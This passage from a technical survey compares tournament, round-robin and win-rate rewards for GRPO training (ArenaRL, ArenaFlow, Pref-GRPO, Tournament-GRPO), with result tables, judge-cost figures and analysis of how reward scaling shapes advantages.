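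With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. This comparison favours the tournament in two ways. The tournament's judge received the model's reasoning and tool use as well as the answer, while the judge for standard GRPO received only the answer. Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was also one of the two final judges. People agreed with the AI evaluations 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the gain reflects only Qwen3-Max's preferences.

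*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from many of the same researchers, included a round-robin whose judge read only final answers. The round-robin reached 32.2% on the same travel tasks, almost double the result for standard GRPO. So comparing responses seems to help even when the judge reads nothing extra.

The same paper reports the number of judge calls and the time taken for eight groups of 16. Separate scoring took 128 calls and 57 minutes, the seeded knockout took 240 calls and 76 minutes, and the round-robin took 960 calls and just over two hours. The tournament counts match one call per comparison, so judging each pair in both orders would double them.

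ArenaFlow converts seeded-knockout ranks into advantages in the same way as ArenaRL, but its judge also identifies the steps that decided each contest. If the response has a positive advantage, those steps get extra credit, with more for steps that decided later rounds, where the opponents should be stronger. The judge also records useful strategies, which the model can look up on later tasks. ArenaFlow scored 55.4% on the travel tasks, compared with 48.6% without the extra credit for steps and 41.2% without the stored strategies.

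### Pref-GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in groups of eight images, using a full round-robin. The model UnifiedReward-Think compared every pair of images in a group, and each image's win rate was its reward. To separate the effect of the reward's form from the effect of the judge, they also trained on win rates computed from ordinary UnifiedReward scores. The higher score in each pair counted as a win, so these rewards contained no new judgements.

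| Reward | Following prompts (UniGenBench) | Following prompts (GenEval) | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

Turning the scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. It also raised the UnifiedReward score more than training on that score directly did. But this change accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over score-based training on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think as the judge, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of direct comparison from the effect of using a different model.

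Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to the wider spread of win rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides both kinds of reward by their standard deviation, which gives the advantages the same overall spread. Win rates also change how the advantages are spaced. If seven images score from 0.800 to 0.806 in even steps, and an eighth that exploits a quirk of the scoring model gets 0.830, using the scores directly gives the eighth image an advantage of 2.59 and all the others negative ones. With win rates, the eighth image still has the largest advantage, but it falls to 1.53, so the quirk influences the model less, and the better half of the group is reinforced.

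The method still worked well when Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the verdicts during training. Its UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the score-based results. The extra comparisons added a manageable amount of time. Computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16.

### Tournament-GRPO

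*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several knockouts on the same group and reshuffles the responses before each round. A response gets one point for every contest it wins. The method adds up each response's points over all the knockouts, then rescales the totals so that the highest-scoring response gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0. Every correctly formatted response then gets another point, and GRPO turns the results into advantages.

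In a variant, the judge sees four responses at a time and picks two to advance. A group of eight then needs three calls per tournament instead of seven, but the other responses shown can affect each choice.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt and a larger Qwen model as the judge. The same judge graded the final reports on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1. "Separate scores" in the table is the average of five methods that score each response on its own.

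| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours to first test | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The best result at these two tests was 55.1, from eight tournaments of the four-at-a-time variant. When training continued past the second test, eight ordinary knockouts reached 55.3. Yang and colleagues recommend tuning the number of repeats together with the format, because different settings did best at different stages. Three knockouts gave the best result in the table at the first test but the worst of the four knockout settings at the second. However, each result comes from a single training run, so ordinary variation between runs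 could explain much of this pattern.

The evidence for tournaments in general was stronger when a model that had played no part in training scored the reports from the first test. All four knockout settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, against 35.5 for the round-robin. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the differences were small. The knockouts scored 51.1 to 52.5, the round-robin 51.7, and the best separate-score method 50.6.

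Knockouts beating a round-robin would be surprising, because a round-robin already includes every pair. Position bias may be one reason. The round-robin made 28 calls, so it judged each pair in only one order, while reshuffling the knockouts lets some pairs meet in both. Chang and colleagues found that judging in both orders matters a great deal. Another possible reason is that knockout points reward the group's winner more heavily.

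The number of calls doesn't predict training time well here. One knockout made fewer calls than scoring each response once, but training took about five times as long. Part of the difference may be because each comparison covers two long reports and each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### How the reward scale shapes training

ArenaRL turns a rank into a reward with

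reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1),

where N is the number of responses in the group and the best response has rank 0. In a group of eight, the rewards run from 1 to 0 in steps of one seventh. After GRPO's normalisation, they always give the advantages in the first row of the table below. An error-free round-robin gives the same values.

The second row shows what Tournament-GRPO's points would lead to if the judge made no mistakes, every response had the correct format, and the software averaged over a very large number of random knockouts.

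| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks or round-robin | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |
| Many knockouts, points | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

More knockouts reduce the luck of the draw, but they don't make the points converge to win rates. The best response always wins all three of its contests, while the second best wins only 1.43 on average. Training therefore concentrates on the best response and lowers the probability of the fourth best, which a round-robin would raise. This may be useful if the judge can reliably pick the best response, but it is risky if the judge's bias often decides the winner.

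In a single knockout tournament, luck mostly determines the middle of the ranking. All four first-round losers get the same points, so if the second-best response meets the best in the first round, as happens in one group out of seven, it gets the same negative advantage as the worst. ArenaRL would use its judge's scores to separate those four, which brings back some of the scoring that the tournament was supposed to replace. Seeding and repeated draws both reduce the problem.

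### When the responses hardly differ

Ranking removes all information about how much the responses differ, so eight nearly identical responses get the same set of advantages as eight that range from excellent to useless. If the judge can't tell the similar responses apart, training reinforces some of them at random, and the updates are just as large as when the responses clearly differ. A tournament can therefore have the same problem as bunched scores, unless direct comparison makes the judge more accurate.

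Win rates from a round-robin keep some of the lost information. In a group of eight, their standard deviation is 0.33 with a perfectly consistent judge. With a judge that flips a coin for each pair, it is typically about 0.19, because most responses win about half their contests. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. Subtracting only the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep it and make updates smaller when the verdicts are inconsistent. Using ranks would not make updates smaller in this way, because sorting the responses restores the full spread.

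Adding a separate score can restore information about absolute quality. Wang and colleagues combined win rates with a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The UniGenBench result rose from 69.5 to 70.0 without obvious reward hacking, but image quality fell slightly. Yang and colleagues also apply an absolute standard by giving a point for correct formatting, but the point cancels out once every response in the group earns it.

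### A moving standard

A response's win rate depends on the other responses in its group. A response that wins five of seven contests early in training might win only one after the model has improved. The average win rate in a round-robin is always 50%, so it can't be used to tell whether the model is getting better. Yang and colleagues therefore use the training rewards only to check that the software is working, and measure progress on separate tests.

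Relative rewards do have an advantage at the start of training, when every response may be poor. Separate scores could all be zero, which would leave the group with no training signal, while a tournament still identifies the least bad response. Zhang and colleagues trained one model without first showing it examples of travel planning. Its score on search tasks rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps.

An anchor generated by the model also changes during training. This partly helps, because a fixed reference answer would eventually lose to every response and no longer separate them. But the anchor is the model's most likely response, which may be better than its random samples. With an error-free judge and only wins and losses, an anchor near the middle of a group of eight puts 84% of pairs in the right order, counting each tie as half correct. An anchor that beats all the others puts only 62.5%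 in order, because the other seven tie. ArenaRL addresses this by also using the judge's scores and by following the anchor comparisons with a knockout tournament. It also trains on the anchor like any other response, although GRPO's theory assumes that every response is a random sample.

Finally, win rates change the target of training. With ordinary rewards, GRPO's target shifts from ordinal towards cardinal as groups get larger. With win rates from a round-robin, and without the division, each response's expected advantage is its chance of beating another response from the current model, minus one half. The target therefore stays ordinal at every group size. In the earlier example of a safe answer that beats a risky one 60% of the time, training would always favour the safe answer, even though the risky one's average reward is four times as high.
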